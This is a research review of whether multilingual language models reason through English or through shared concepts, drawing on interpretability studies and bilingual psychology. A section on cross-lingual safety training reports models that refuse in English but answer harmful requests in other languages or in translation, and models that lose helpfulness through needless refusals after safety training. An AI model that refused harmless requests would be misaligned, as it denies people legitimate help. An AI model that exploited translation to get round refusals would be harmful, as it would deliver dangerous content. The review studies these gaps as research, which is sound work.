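Single-word prompts are rather artificial, but the pattern also appears in natural text. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, gave Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages and compared the next Chinese token with its English translation. From layer 17 until layer 31, close to the end, the hidden states were substantially closer to the English token. (In a model trained mostly on Chinese, the roles of the two languages were reversed.)

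Results on factual questions make the English pivot look more useful. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, asked Llama-3.2-3B for facts such as the main religion of Thailand, using 2,862 items in six languages. The model answered 21.3% correctly. When it answered correctly, the English answer began to rise in the ranking around layer 10 and ranked first on average at layer 21, and the answer in the language of the question overtook it only in the last layers. In 21.7% of the errors, the right English answer appeared in the middle layers but the final answer was wrong. Such errors would be expected if the model found the answer in English and then failed to translate it.

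Lu and colleagues tried to repair the last step. They took the average hidden state for prompts that explicitly ask for a translation, subtracted the average for factual questions, and added the difference at layer 21. When the intermediate English answer was right, the final answer was right 67.74% of the time, up from 39.56%. This vector and a second one, which strengthened recall of the fact, together raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points.

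Because these experiments intervene on the model, they are better evidence than the logit lens alone that the route through English matters for the answer. Lu and colleagues also found, however, that the final step differs somewhat from ordinary translation. When the model answered a factual question, it converted its English answer into the target language in the same late layers it used to translate a word on request, but the patterns of activity in those layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. The added vector helped by making the conversion more like requested translation, which would hardly have been necessary if the model had already been translating in the usual way.

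The claim that models work through English in particular looks weaker when more languages are tested. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) had two models translate 400 words from three languages into 36. More than 91% of each model's correct answers had been correct at an earlier layer in a language other than the target. But English accounted for only 48.5% of the correct middle-layer answers in Llama-3.1 and 30.7% in Aya-23, which was trained for 23 languages. Most of the rest were in other widely used languages. The instructions were always in English, which if anything should have raised the English share. So the models usually produced the right meaning before the target word, but English was only the most common of several languages in which that meaning appeared.

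Similarity between the hidden states for English and other languages is another kind of evidence, but it does not by itself show that a model works through English. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that in R1-Qwen-32B the hidden states for widely used languages resemble those for English more closely than the hidden states for rarer languages do, and suggests that this reflects an English-centred route. But the hidden states for French and German may both resemble those for English because all three resemble a common representation. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing French with German.

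### Content words and function words

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) defend a stronger version of the pivot view than Wendler and colleagues do. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, they argue that models make their key decisions in a space closest to English, whatever the languages of the prompt and the answer. They studied open-ended writing, in which the model produces whole sentences and many continuations are acceptable.

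They had four models each write 720 sentences from prompts in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. For every word, they used the logit lens to collect the English words that appeared in the hidden states, and GPT-4o judged whether any of these was an exact translation or a close synonym. If so, they counted the word as routed through English. The percentages in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* are:

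| Model | Training languages | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 72 | 67 | 72 | 71 | 70 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69 | 63 | 71 | 69 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 51 | 57 | 58 | 55 | 55 |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 58 | 49 | 50 | 41 | 50 |

The second column counts the main languages the developers say they trained the model for. The share falls as the number of languages rises, but this does not explain why Mixtral and Llama differ so much in French and German, which are main training languages of both.

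Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but prepositions, articles and conjunctions seldom did in Llama and Aya. The averages don't show this difference. When Llama continued a French sentence about a boat, "eau", "lac" and "soleil" appeared first as "water", "lake" and "sun", but "du" and "le" did not appear in English first. In a Dutch sentence, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote "kweken", as if it had already selected the verb.

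Schut and colleagues conclude that models choose content words near English and handle function words in the language of the text. This adds to earlier work, which had mostly looked at nouns. But function words would probably behave this way even if concepts belonged to no language. French "du" has no single-word English equivalent for the lens to detect, and the choice between "le" and "la" depends on French gender. These words carry little meaning that French and English speakers would share. The counting method is also limited, because words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch and English, cannot show which language the model used, and a search through dozens of layers will produce some matches by chance.

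### Steering with English words

In their second test, Schut and colleagues changed the hidden states. To make a model write about love, say, one can subtract its hidden state for "hate" from its hidden state for "love" and add the difference $v$, multiplied by a constant $\gamma$, while the model writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma v$$

The researchers used this method, called steering, for 72 target words, computing the difference from sentences in each of the five languages. They added a second vector to keep the output in the intended language, and counted an attempt as successful if the target word appeared and the text stayed coherent. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked best, even compared with vectors from the language of the prompt and output.

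They argue that if concepts were universal, vectors from all languages should work equally well. This doesn't follow, because each vector is an estimate of a concept's direction from a handful of sentences, and the English estimate may be more accurate. The models were trained on far more English, and they split English words into fewer pieces. Llama-3.1-70B uses an average of 1.39 tokens for the English test words, 1.80 for the Mandarin ones and more than 2 for the French, German and Dutch ones. Vectors for the same concept from different languages also had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so they mostly pointed the same way. The English advantage doesn't always appear, either. When Wu and colleagues steered Spanish and Chinese text towards positive or negative sentiment, English words worked about as well as words from the language of the text.

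A third experiment by Schut and colleagues seems to fit shared concepts at least as well. They took the hidden states for one fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in Dutch and in English, and mixed them in varying proportions:

$$\alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English}}$$

The models generally still gave the right city, with accuracy between that for the two original languages. One would expect this if each hidden state were the sum of a shared part for OTTAWA and a separate part for the language. The mixtures most often produced answers in English. Schut and colleagues take this as further evidence of an English-centred space, but it could also reflect a bias only in the choice of output language.

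They suggest two ways to reconcile their results with those of Wendler and colleagues. A model may encode a concept in several ways and use only one of them when it writes, or it may process single-word tasks differently from free writing. Both are possible, but the evidence that the model favors English is much stronger than the evidence that it has chosen an English word.

### Whether a steady latent language helps

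If a model works best when it works through one particular language, disrupting that language should make its answers worse. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (Ozaki et al., 2025) tested this on Gemma3, Qwen2.5 and LLM-jp-3, which were trained mainly on English, Chinese and Japanese text respectively. The models filled gaps in translation questions and in questions about geography and culture. Before each question, the researchers inserted irrelevant text about a region's culture and history, written in one of the three languages and filling 20% to 100% of the maximum input length.

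They measured consistency with the logit lens in the second half of the layers. Let $P_{l,v}$ be the probability that layer $l$ uses language $v$, and let $D_l$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the token probabilities at layers $l$ and $l+1$, a measure of how much they differ. The score for language $v$ is a weighted average of these changes,

$$\text{Score}(v) = \frac{\sum_l (P_{l,v} + P_{l+1,v})\, D_l}{\sum_l (P_{l,v} + P_{l+1,v})}$$

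where the sums include only layers after which some language other than $v$ is the most probable. The model's overall score is the lowest score for any language, and a low score means a steady latent language. The hypothesis therefore predicts a strong negative correlation between score and accuracy.

The results were mixed. For English questions about geography and culture with inserted English text, LLM-jp-3 had a correlation of −0.97, as predicted, but Gemma3 had a correlation of +0.98. Gemma3's accuracy fell from 29% to 12% as the inserted text grew, while its score stayed at about 0.02. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that models do not always need a consistent latent language to perform well, since they adapt to the target language near the final layers.

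That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment is weak evidence about pivots either way. Each correlation comes from only five points, and for Gemma3 the score varies only in the third decimal place. Very long irrelevant passages can also reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to language. The Gemma3 result does show that a steady latent language is not enough to protect a model's answers.

### How far word association fits

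The pivot view is the closest counterpart in models to word association. The cloze task is rather like naming a picture in a second language, because the model has to find the concept without being given the word. The English word then appears in the lens before the Chinese one, as word association would predict.

The reasons for taking this route are less similar. Learners attach new words to L1 words they already know, whereas Llama-2 had no previously learned English vocabulary to attach Chinese words to. The model also computes the scores for 花 and "flower" in the same step, after the last layer. Only the logit lens computes a score for "flower" at layer 50. The model's later layers receive only the hidden state, so they cannot depend on that score.

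A learner who relies on word association should be unable to produce "fleur" if they cannot remember "flower". Researchers could test a model for the same dependence by removing the part of its middle hidden states that points along the row for "flower" and checking whether it still produces 花. If it usually did, the English word would be a by-product of the concept. The case for a lexical pivot would be much stronger if the model failed, and failed less often when researchers removed the part along the row for a French or German translation instead.

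Wendler and colleagues attribute the closeness to English to the amount of English in training, a different cause from the order of learning. Their explanation fits the differences between models fairly well. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) used similar translation prompts and found that English competed strongly with the target language in Llama-2-7B, less in Aya-23 and least in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. However, it also found that the strength of the English signal depends on the probe.

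## The view that models hold concepts apart from any language

Most of the evidence that models hold concepts apart from any language comes from activation patching and other experiments that change hidden states. On this view, the counterpart of concept mediation in people, a model that reads "fleur" forms much the same representation of FLOWER as it would from the German "Blume", and it represents the language of the answer separately. In the simplest version, the hidden state for a concept $C$ in language $\ell$ is a sum

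$$z_{C,\ell} = z_C + z_\ell$$

whose two parts lie at right angles, so that either can change without the other. If meaning and language were entangled, no such split would exist, and changing the language would change the concept too.

### Moving BOOK into a prompt about LEMON

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, looked for this split in the smallest Llama-2, whose layers they number from 0 to 31. Their source prompt gave five German words with Italian translations and then the German word for "book". Their target prompt did the same from French into Chinese and ended with the French word for "lemon". For each of 200 pairs of prompts, they patched the hidden state at the last position from the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time. They accepted any translation listed in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary.

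The answer depended on the layer:

| Layer | Most likely answer | Concept comes from | Output language comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | Target prompt | Target prompt |
| 12–16 | "limone" ("lemon" in Italian) | Target prompt | Source prompt |
| 16–31 | "libro" ("book" in Italian) | Source prompt | Source prompt |

Up to layer 11, the last position contains nothing specific to the translation. Dumas and colleagues could replace its state with one from a prompt that paired random words in random languages without reducing accuracy, because the later layers drew the necessary information from other positions. From layer 12, the inserted state specifies Italian but not yet a concept, so the model takes LEMON from the target prompt and writes it in Italian, which is not the correct answer to either prompt. From about layer 16, the inserted state also specifies BOOK.

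Llama 2 therefore seems to determine the output language before the concept. The middle stage was less pronounced in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5, so the two steps probably overlap more in those models. The order may also depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work that found the reverse order for factual questions.

BOOK never appeared in Chinese (书), because the last position already contains Italian by the time it contains BOOK. The researchers then moved to an earlier position, the last token of the word to be translated, where the hidden state represents the word the model has just read. Because several later layers draw on this position, the researchers replaced the hidden state at one layer and at every layer after it. When they started at any layer up to 15, the model gave 书 with high probability.

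### Averaging a concept over five languages

Dumas and colleagues consider two explanations. If concept and language are independent, the model identifies BOOK from the German word and then expresses it in Chinese the same way whatever the source language. If they are entangled, the model has only a German version of BOOK and needs a procedure specific to translating German into Chinese. For $n$ languages, independence requires $n$ procedures, one for each output language, and entanglement requires $n(n-1)$, one for each ordered pair. For the 23 languages of Aya-23, that is 23 procedures versus 506. This makes independence look more plausible, but the result with 书 is compatible with both.

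To separate them, the researchers built five source prompts for the same concept. The words for "book" were in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the prompts asked for translations into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. They averaged the five hidden states at the word and inserted the average into the French–Chinese prompt. If concept and language are independent, the average is

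$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{C,\ell_i} = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}$$

If a model represents concepts separately from language, averaging its representations of one concept across five languages keeps the concept at full strength and mixes only the language part. If concept and language are entangled, the average mixes five different things, and the translation should be worse.

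The average worked better than a single hidden state in Llama-2 in its smallest and largest sizes, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. Averaging over five prompts with different examples but the same two languages did not help, so the gain came from the variety of languages. Dumas and colleagues suggest that the average acts like a majority vote. The model may derive a slightly wrong concept from the word in one language, but it is unlikely to make the same mistake in all five.

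The strongest form of entanglement, in which the five versions of BOOK have nothing in common, now looks very unlikely. Five states of equal length, at right angles to one another, would each have a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, with their average. It would be strange if the model translated better from that average than from one of the original states.

However, Chinese was both one of the input languages and the language of the answer, so one of the five prompts contained 书, and the model might have picked it out of the mixture. A further experiment mostly rules this out. The researchers inserted averaged states into prompts that ask for a definition, and compared the model's definitions with BabelNet's. The results were about as good as when they asked the model directly, or better. For the English definitions, none of the averaged states came from a prompt containing English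 words.

Averaging cannot show that the shared part is neutral between languages. If the model converted every word into some internal form of the English "book", all five states would contain that form, and the average would preserve it. Averaging also does not show that the languages share the whole meaning. The average keeps what the five words have in common and weakens the rest, but the model may need only the common part to find the right Chinese word. The concepts were also easy, taken from a list of 200 things that can be drawn. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study more complex concepts, or language-specific ones such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", a feeling of solitude and closeness to nature in the woods.

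### Attention heads that carry concepts

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, components that copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Researchers already knew of induction heads, which copy text one token at a time. If "ax" followed "w" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "ax" more likely after the next "w". Copying token by token is not much use for translation, because a word and its equivalent often have different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads that copy a word as a unit, and called them concept induction heads.

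They searched for these heads with names and words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which is split into "w", "ax" and "wing". An intact prompt contained random tokens followed by "waxwing", and then the same random tokens again, so the model had reason to expect "waxwing" next. In a corrupted prompt, the first half was different and there was nothing to repeat. Just before the word was due, the researchers patched one head's output from the intact prompt into the corrupted one. The head's score was the resulting change in the probability of the word's second token, $c_2$, averaged over 1,024 examples:

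$$\text{score} = \text{average of } \big[P(c_2 \mid \text{patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted})\big]$$

A head that raises the probability of "ax", two tokens ahead, is probably copying the whole word, since a head that copied only the next token would raise the probability of "w" instead. The high-scoring heads also tended to attend to the word's last token, where models usually gather its meaning.

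Feucht and colleagues then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages from unrelated text. The model saw a list of ten words and had to continue a second list, which gave their translations, synonyms or antonyms, or simply repeated them. Without its concept induction heads, Llama-2 became worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Without its ordinary induction heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. When the researchers disabled 32 ordinary heads and had it copy a sentence, it wrote a paraphrase. They compare this to deep dyslexia, in which a brain injury leaves people able to reach a word's meaning but not its exact form, so that one patient read "canary" as "parrot". (The separation was less clear in Pythia, one of the four models they tested, and for words of a single token.)

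The next experiment combined one prompt's concept with another prompt's output language at the last position, which Dumas and colleagues could not do. The researchers took the outputs of the 80 highest-scoring concept heads while Llama-2 translated "child" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted them while it translated another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child". They then did the same with function vector heads, which pass information about the prompt's task to later layers. Inserting these heads' outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one changed the output language to English but did not change the concept.

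These results are better evidence for independence than the averaging test, since they show that some components carry the concept without the language and others do the reverse. But the two sets overlap somewhat, since in both Llama-2 and Llama 3 the head with the highest concept score also had the highest function vector score. Feucht and colleagues also expect the concepts to be biased towards English.

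### "The opposite of small" in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles a full sentence asking for the opposite of "small", written in English, French and Chinese. Anthropic released the model in October 2024. The researchers drew attribution graphs using a 30-million-feature replacement model that imitates the parts of each layer that work on one position at a time. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes how they build and check such graphs.

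The three graphs were very similar. Features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, and these features responded in all three languages. Other features tracked the language of the text, partly from the opening quotation mark, and combined with the features for largeness to produce the right word, such as "grand" in French. Of 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after the researchers removed the minor ones, so the model did not rely on exactly the same features each time.

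Lindsey and colleagues divide the task into an operation (finding the opposite), an operand (small) and a language. They tested whether the model represents these separately by replacing the features for each in turn:

| Part replaced | Where | New features | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Last position, middle layers | Synonym, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
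| Operand | The word "small", early layers | Hot, from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Last position, first few layers | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The first two replacements are the more informative, because features taken from an English prompt had the right effect in French and Chinese. If Claude had a separate French feature for smallness, replacing the English one should have done little to a French sentence. The effects did not come easily, however. To turn opposites into synonyms, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their normal strength. The answer changed at about four times normal strength in all three languages, which is some reassurance that the features work in a similar way in each. (They also found that the shared features favour English at the output.)

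The researchers checked whether this sharing was general with paragraphs on many topics and their French and Chinese translations. If $A$ is the set of features active anywhere in a paragraph and $B$ is the set for its translation, their measure of overlap is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Translations shared the most features, relative to unrelated paragraphs, in the model's middle layers. Features near the beginning and end of the model were highly language-specific. The overlap between translations was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

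Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) later reported that the overlap increases with the length of the text. Longer texts might simply accumulate more accidental activations, so the researchers compared single sentences from English and French versions of a paragraph. The last sentences overlapped more than the first, even though they were not longer on average. With unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. Both results suggest that the model builds up a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads, and that this representation is largely shared between the two languages. The researchers present these results as preliminary and informal.

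Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. They also acknowledge that the graphs describe the replacement model, which imitates Claude imperfectly, and that the method takes the attention heads' behaviour as given. This is a serious gap here, because the features for opposites seem to turn "small" into "large" mainly by changing where the heads attend, so the graph leaves out the central step of the task. The replacement experiments are more convincing than the graphs because they changed the output of Claude itself, but they cover only one simple sentence in three widely used languages.

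### Shared features for grammar

Grammar is a harder test because languages divide it up differently. Turkish has no grammatical gender, for instance, and the same noun often has different genders in different languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, with Aya-23-8B. For each of 23 languages, and each grammatical category the language marks, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a simple classifier to recognise the category from the hidden states in the middle layer. They then found the 32 features that influenced each classifier most.

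For the same category, these sets of features overlapped by up to 50% between languages, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. The overlap was about as large in Llama as in Aya, even though Aya's developers designed it to be multilingual. When the researchers removed every feature that at least two languages shared, the classifiers' performance on Llama fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%.

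The method may exaggerate the overlap. Brinkmann and colleagues trained the network that finds the features on mostly English text, so it had little chance to learn features that occur only in, say, Turkish. They checked that it could reconstruct the hidden states for other languages well, which makes a large error less likely.

They also changed single features while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often switched a sentence from present to past, or from singular to plural, and rarely affected any other grammatical category. Some categories required changing more than one feature, and the researchers usually had to set features to values outside their normal range, which sometimes produced nonsense. Some features that strongly affected a classifier had little effect on what the model wrote. The classifier results are therefore stronger evidence about whether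 the model represents grammar than about how it uses grammar.

These results fit reasonably well with Schut and colleagues' finding that Llama does not route function words such as "le" through English. A model could use the same representation of "masculine singular" for French and German, and choose between "le" and "der" only in its last layers.

### How far training in English carries over

If a model holds concepts apart from language, training it in English should change how it behaves in other languages. Anthropic draws this conclusion from the graphs for "small", and Brinkmann and colleagues use shared features to explain why training a model in one language to avoid toxic text also works in others. The same prediction follows from the pivot view, since a model that works through English would also benefit from English training. Such transfer is therefore evidence against separate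 processing for each language, but it does not show whether the model uses an English pivot or neutral concepts.

Early results on instruction following gave this view some support. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) summarises two 2024 studies of models trained mainly on English. In one, instruction data in two or three languages was necessary and sufficient for the model to answer in the user's language. In the other, 40 non-English examples gave results at least as good as training in the user's language alone. A natural interpretation is that the English examples teach the task and the others mostly teach the model which language to answer in. One would expect this if the model represents the task and the language separately.

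Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, measured the carry-over for reasoning. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers, on nine models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model separately in 11 languages on 62 kinds of problem, including arithmetic and logic. These are the average improvements on new problems of the same kinds, in percentage points:

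| Language of the test | After training in English | After training in that language | English as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 22.9 | 26.4 | 87% |
| French | 21.8 | 25.6 | 85% |
| Chinese | 20.5 | 27.5 | 75% |
| Bengali | 22.7 | 30.7 | 74% |
| Telugu | 18.9 | 31.2 | 61% |
| Swahili | 17.3 | 32.2 | 54% |

Most of the benefit carries over to German and French, and about half to Swahili. On 30 kinds of problem that were not in the training data, training in English was nearly as good as training in Chinese for tests in Chinese (8.5 points against 8.9) and as good as training in German for tests in German (both 8.7). Perhaps the advantage of training in the language of the test comes largely from familiarity with how the problems are worded.

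These numbers are weak evidence about hidden states. Dobler and colleagues also rewarded the models for writing out their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the problem, and the models did so about 90% of the time even on languages absent from training. A model that can read Swahili can restate a Swahili problem in English and then use everything it learned in English, without having any language-neutral concepts.

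Refusing harmful requests is a cleaner test because it needs no written reasoning. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) started with two Llama 3.1 models from which other developers had removed the tendency to refuse. They trained both on 2,889 harmful requests in English, each paired with a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one. They tested the models on 1,400 requests in each of 12 European languages. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 59% to 2.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 68% to 5.1% in the 70-billion-parameter model.

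The larger model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Training on all 12 languages, with 12 times as many examples, reduced its average rate of harmful answers to 0.5%. Krasnodębska and colleagues seem right to conclude that English training is not enough to make a model safe in other languages. But the result is still fairly strong evidence of shared concepts, since the English examples eliminated about 73% of the harmful answers even in Slovenian.

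This result probably overstates what English training could do from scratch. Both models had learned to refuse before someone removed the behaviour by deleting a single direction from their hidden states, and the English examples may have reconnected a mechanism that was still largely in place. The smaller model also became much less likely to answer in the language of the question, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. It had learned to refuse requests in these languages but often wrote the refusal in a different one.

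Other measurements vary a good deal:

- *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that safety training in widely used languages alone left Qwen3-8B giving harmful answers to 5.9% of the requests in one multilingual test and 23.4% in another.
- *CroCo* (2026) found that a model trained to score answers by English speakers' preferences could rank answers usefully in most of the other languages tested.
- *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) found that a model fully trained on English data about hate speech became worse at classifying it in other languages than it had been before the training.
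- *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models before and after safety training, in English and five other languages. Most of the others lost more helpfulness on harmless requests than English did, and many also gained less protection.

The last result fits poorly with a simple version of the view. If a request activated the same concept of harm in every language, the protection and the needless refusals should both be about equal across languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) cites several studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models refused a request in English but answered it in translation, especially in languages with little training text.

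Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the smaller model in each language separately. In seven of the eleven other languages, English training left fewer harmful answers than training in the language itself. In Latvian, 6.2% of answers were harmful after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. But after Latvian training, 35% of answers in English were harmful. If both languages fed into one shared concept of a harmful request, training should carry over about equally well in either direction. Part of the difference may come from the training examples, which language models wrote and may have written less well in Latvian. Unless that explains the difference, much of what the model learned from the Latvian examples must have become attached to Latvian text and not to a concept that English shares.

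## The view that languages share meanings only in part

The poor carry-over of safety training from Latvian to English is hard to explain if both languages use a single concept of a harmful request, but it does not require two unrelated concepts. A word and its translation may share only part of their meaning. Psychologists have developed several versions of this view for bilingual people, and it may also apply to models whose answers change with the language of the prompt.

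### Translations with overlapping meanings

In the distributed feature model, which Annette de Groot proposed in 1992, each word connects to a set of meaning elements rather than a single concept unit, and its translation connects to an overlapping set. (De Groot called the elements features, but they are unrelated to the features in a language model.) She expected more overlap for concrete words than for abstract ones, because fathers and apples are much the same everywhere, while people learn the meaning of a word like "idea" mostly from how others use it.

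Suppose, with invented numbers, that "father" and the Dutch "vader" connect to 10 elements each and have 9 in common, while "idea" and "idee" connect to 10 each and have 4 in common. The shared elements as a proportion of all the elements in either set are then

$$\frac{9}{10+10-9} \approx 82\% \qquad\qquad \frac{4}{10+10-4} = 25\%$$

When a speaker translates "father", its 10 elements become active and pass activation to the Dutch words that connect to them. "Vader" receives activation from 9 elements, but when the speaker translates "idea", "idee" receives it from only 4. If a word becomes available after collecting a fixed amount of activation, "idee" takes 2.25 times as long as "vader". Another word, such as "gedachte" (thought), might also connect to 4 of the elements of "idea", and the speaker would then have to choose between the two words.

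Translation times fit this account. In *Word translation at three levels of proficiency in a second language* (1997), three groups of 20 Dutch speakers, each group with a different level of English fluency, translated words between Dutch and English in both directions. The words varied in how easily people can picture what they name, in frequency and in whether they were cognates, and the pattern of results was similar in all three groups. But people could also be slower to translate abstract words because they have more translations to choose from.

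Van Hell and De Groot (1998), in *Conceptual representation in bilingual memory*, used a task that does not involve translating. Dutch–English bilinguals saw a word and gave the first word that came to mind, once in the word's language and once in the other. (This task is also called word association, but it is different from the route of that name.) If a word and its translation have the same meaning, the two answers should often be translations of each other. This happened more often for concrete words than for abstract ones, and more often for cognates than for other words. Van Hell and De Groot concluded that concrete words and cognates share more of their meaning across languages. However, people may also give two different answers to "idea" if asked twice in English, so the comparison has to allow for variation within one language.

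The result for cognates is harder to explain, since it isn't obvious why words that look alike should also be closer in meaning. Pavlenko objects that being a cognate is a property of words, not of concepts. Learners may assume that similar words share a meaning, as many American students do when they take the Spanish "embarazada" (pregnant) to mean "embarrassed". The distributed feature model can't distinguish such a mistake from real overlap in meaning.

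A priming experiment with Spanish–English bilinguals gives some support to this objection. In *Masked translation priming with cognates and noncognates*, cognate status affected how much a word primed its translation, but concreteness mattered only when the target appeared 100 milliseconds after the start of the prime, not 50. If shared meaning explained both effects, they should appear at about the same time, so the cognate effect probably comes at least partly from the words' form.

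### Why an L1 word primes its translation better

Priming between languages is often stronger in one direction than the other, even though the overlap between two sets of meanings is the same in both directions. In masked priming, the prime appears so briefly that participants rarely notice it, which makes deliberate guessing unlikely. Priming is still weaker from L2 to L1 than from L1 to L2 when participants decide whether the target is a word (lexical decision). But in three experiments in *The role of polysemy in masked semantic and translation priming*, Finkbeiner, Forster and colleagues found clear priming from L2 to L1 when participants judged whether the target belonged to a category.

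Their explanation, the Sense Model, is based on the fact that most words have several senses. If $S_p$ is the set of senses a person knows for the prime and $S_t$ the set for the target, priming depends on the proportion of the target's senses that the prime activates:

$$\frac{|S_p \cap S_t|}{|S_t|}$$

An English speaker knows that "head" can mean a part of the body, a leader, the top of a page, the foam on a beer or one side of a coin. If they are just starting to learn French, they may know "tête" only as the part of the body. "Head" then activates the only sense of "tête" they know (1/1), while "tête" activates one of the five senses of "head" (1/5). If the task is to decide whether "head" is a part of the body, the other four senses are irrelevant, and each word activates the only relevant sense of the other (1/1).

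This explanation is neat because it covers both tasks with one assumption. Later experiments also found priming from L2 to L1 for words that belonged to the category, but not when the category was ad hoc, which would be less likely to pick out a particular sense. It is less clear why deciding whether "head" is a word should depend on how many of its senses are active. A useful test would be whether L1 words with only one sense benefit from L2 primes even in lexical decision, as the model predicts.

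In the example, the meanings overlap only partly because the learner doesn't yet know the other senses of "tête". So the Sense Model can explain a learner's asymmetry without any difference between the two languages. Pavlenko's argument is about differences that remain when speakers know both words well.

### Cups, bottles and jealousy

Pavlenko distinguishes a word's links to concepts from the concepts themselves. The Finnish "kieli" means both "tongue" and "language", and one Finnish speaker said in English that a man "bit himself in the language". Finnish speakers know that tongues and languages are different things, so the mistake is in the link. An English speaker who asks in Russian for a "chashka" when they want a paper cup has the wrong boundary for the concept itself, because Russian speakers class paper and plastic cups with glasses ("stakany").

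A typical picture-naming experiment would not reveal the difference between the English "cup" and the Russian "chashka", because it uses a picture of one china cup with a handle, which both words describe. Pavlenko therefore prefers experiments in which people name or sort many objects or situations.

One such study took place in Belgium. The psychologists Ameel, Storms, Malt and Sloman, some of whose work appeared first in *Linguistic diversity and the bilingual lexicon* (2004), reported in 2005 how speakers of Dutch, speakers of French and people who had grown up with both named pictures of household objects. The people who spoke only one of the languages divided the objects as follows:

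| Dutch word | French word | How the categories compare |
|---|---|---|
| tas (cup) | tasse | Every "tas" is a "tasse", and so are two other objects |
| bord (plate) | assiette | The same except for one object on each side |
| kom (bowl) | bol, plat | The Dutch category is divided between the two French ones |
| fles (bottle) | bouteille, flacon | 25 objects are divided almost equally |
| bus (can) | None | The objects are spread over six French categories |

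These words are all concrete, so the results are evidence against the distributed feature model's prediction that translations of concrete words share nearly all their meaning. They also suggest that researchers have to measure the overlap for each pair of words.

The bilinguals' Dutch and French categories were more alike. They called the same 14 drinking containers "tas" and "tasse", and their "bouteille" covered more objects than that of other French speakers, which brought it closer to "fles". Lehigh University's *Word learning and the representation of meaning in first and second languages*, a summary of Malt's research, describes this as convergence towards a common set of categories, and notes that people exposed to two languages from birth may never fully match other speakers of either. So even where Dutch and French divide objects differently, a person who speaks both may hold something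 closer to a single compromise concept.

People who learn a second language later in life can keep the two languages' categories apart, at least when naming. The Russian "revnost'" covers jealousy in love and between siblings, while the English "jealousy" also covers envy, as in "I'm so jealous of your holiday". Stepanova Sachs and Coley (2006) gave short descriptions of jealousy and envy situations to Russian speakers, English speakers and Russian–English bilinguals who had learned English as teenagers or adults. The bilinguals named the situations like Russian speakers when using Russian and like English speakers when using English. But when they chose which two of three situations belonged together, they grouped envy with jealousy, as the English speakers did and the Russian speakers did not.

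Pavlenko takes this as a sign that learning English had blurred a boundary between Russian concepts. The result also shows that people can sort things differently from how they name them. These bilinguals seem to have had two sets of rules for using words but one sense of which situations were alike, so a difference in naming isn't always a difference in how a person thinks about the things named.

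Some words have no counterpart in another language. Russian, for example, has no word for "privacy". Pavlenko showed people short films that could be seen as portraying invasions of privacy. Monolingual Russian speakers never commented on how close the characters were to one another, and neither did Russian–English bilinguals who had never lived among English speakers, although several of these bilinguals could define "privacy". Bilinguals living in the United States did comment on it, even when they told the story in Russian, with phrases such as "he is invading her solitude". A concept that someone acquires through one language can therefore affect what they say in another, even if the other language has no word for it.

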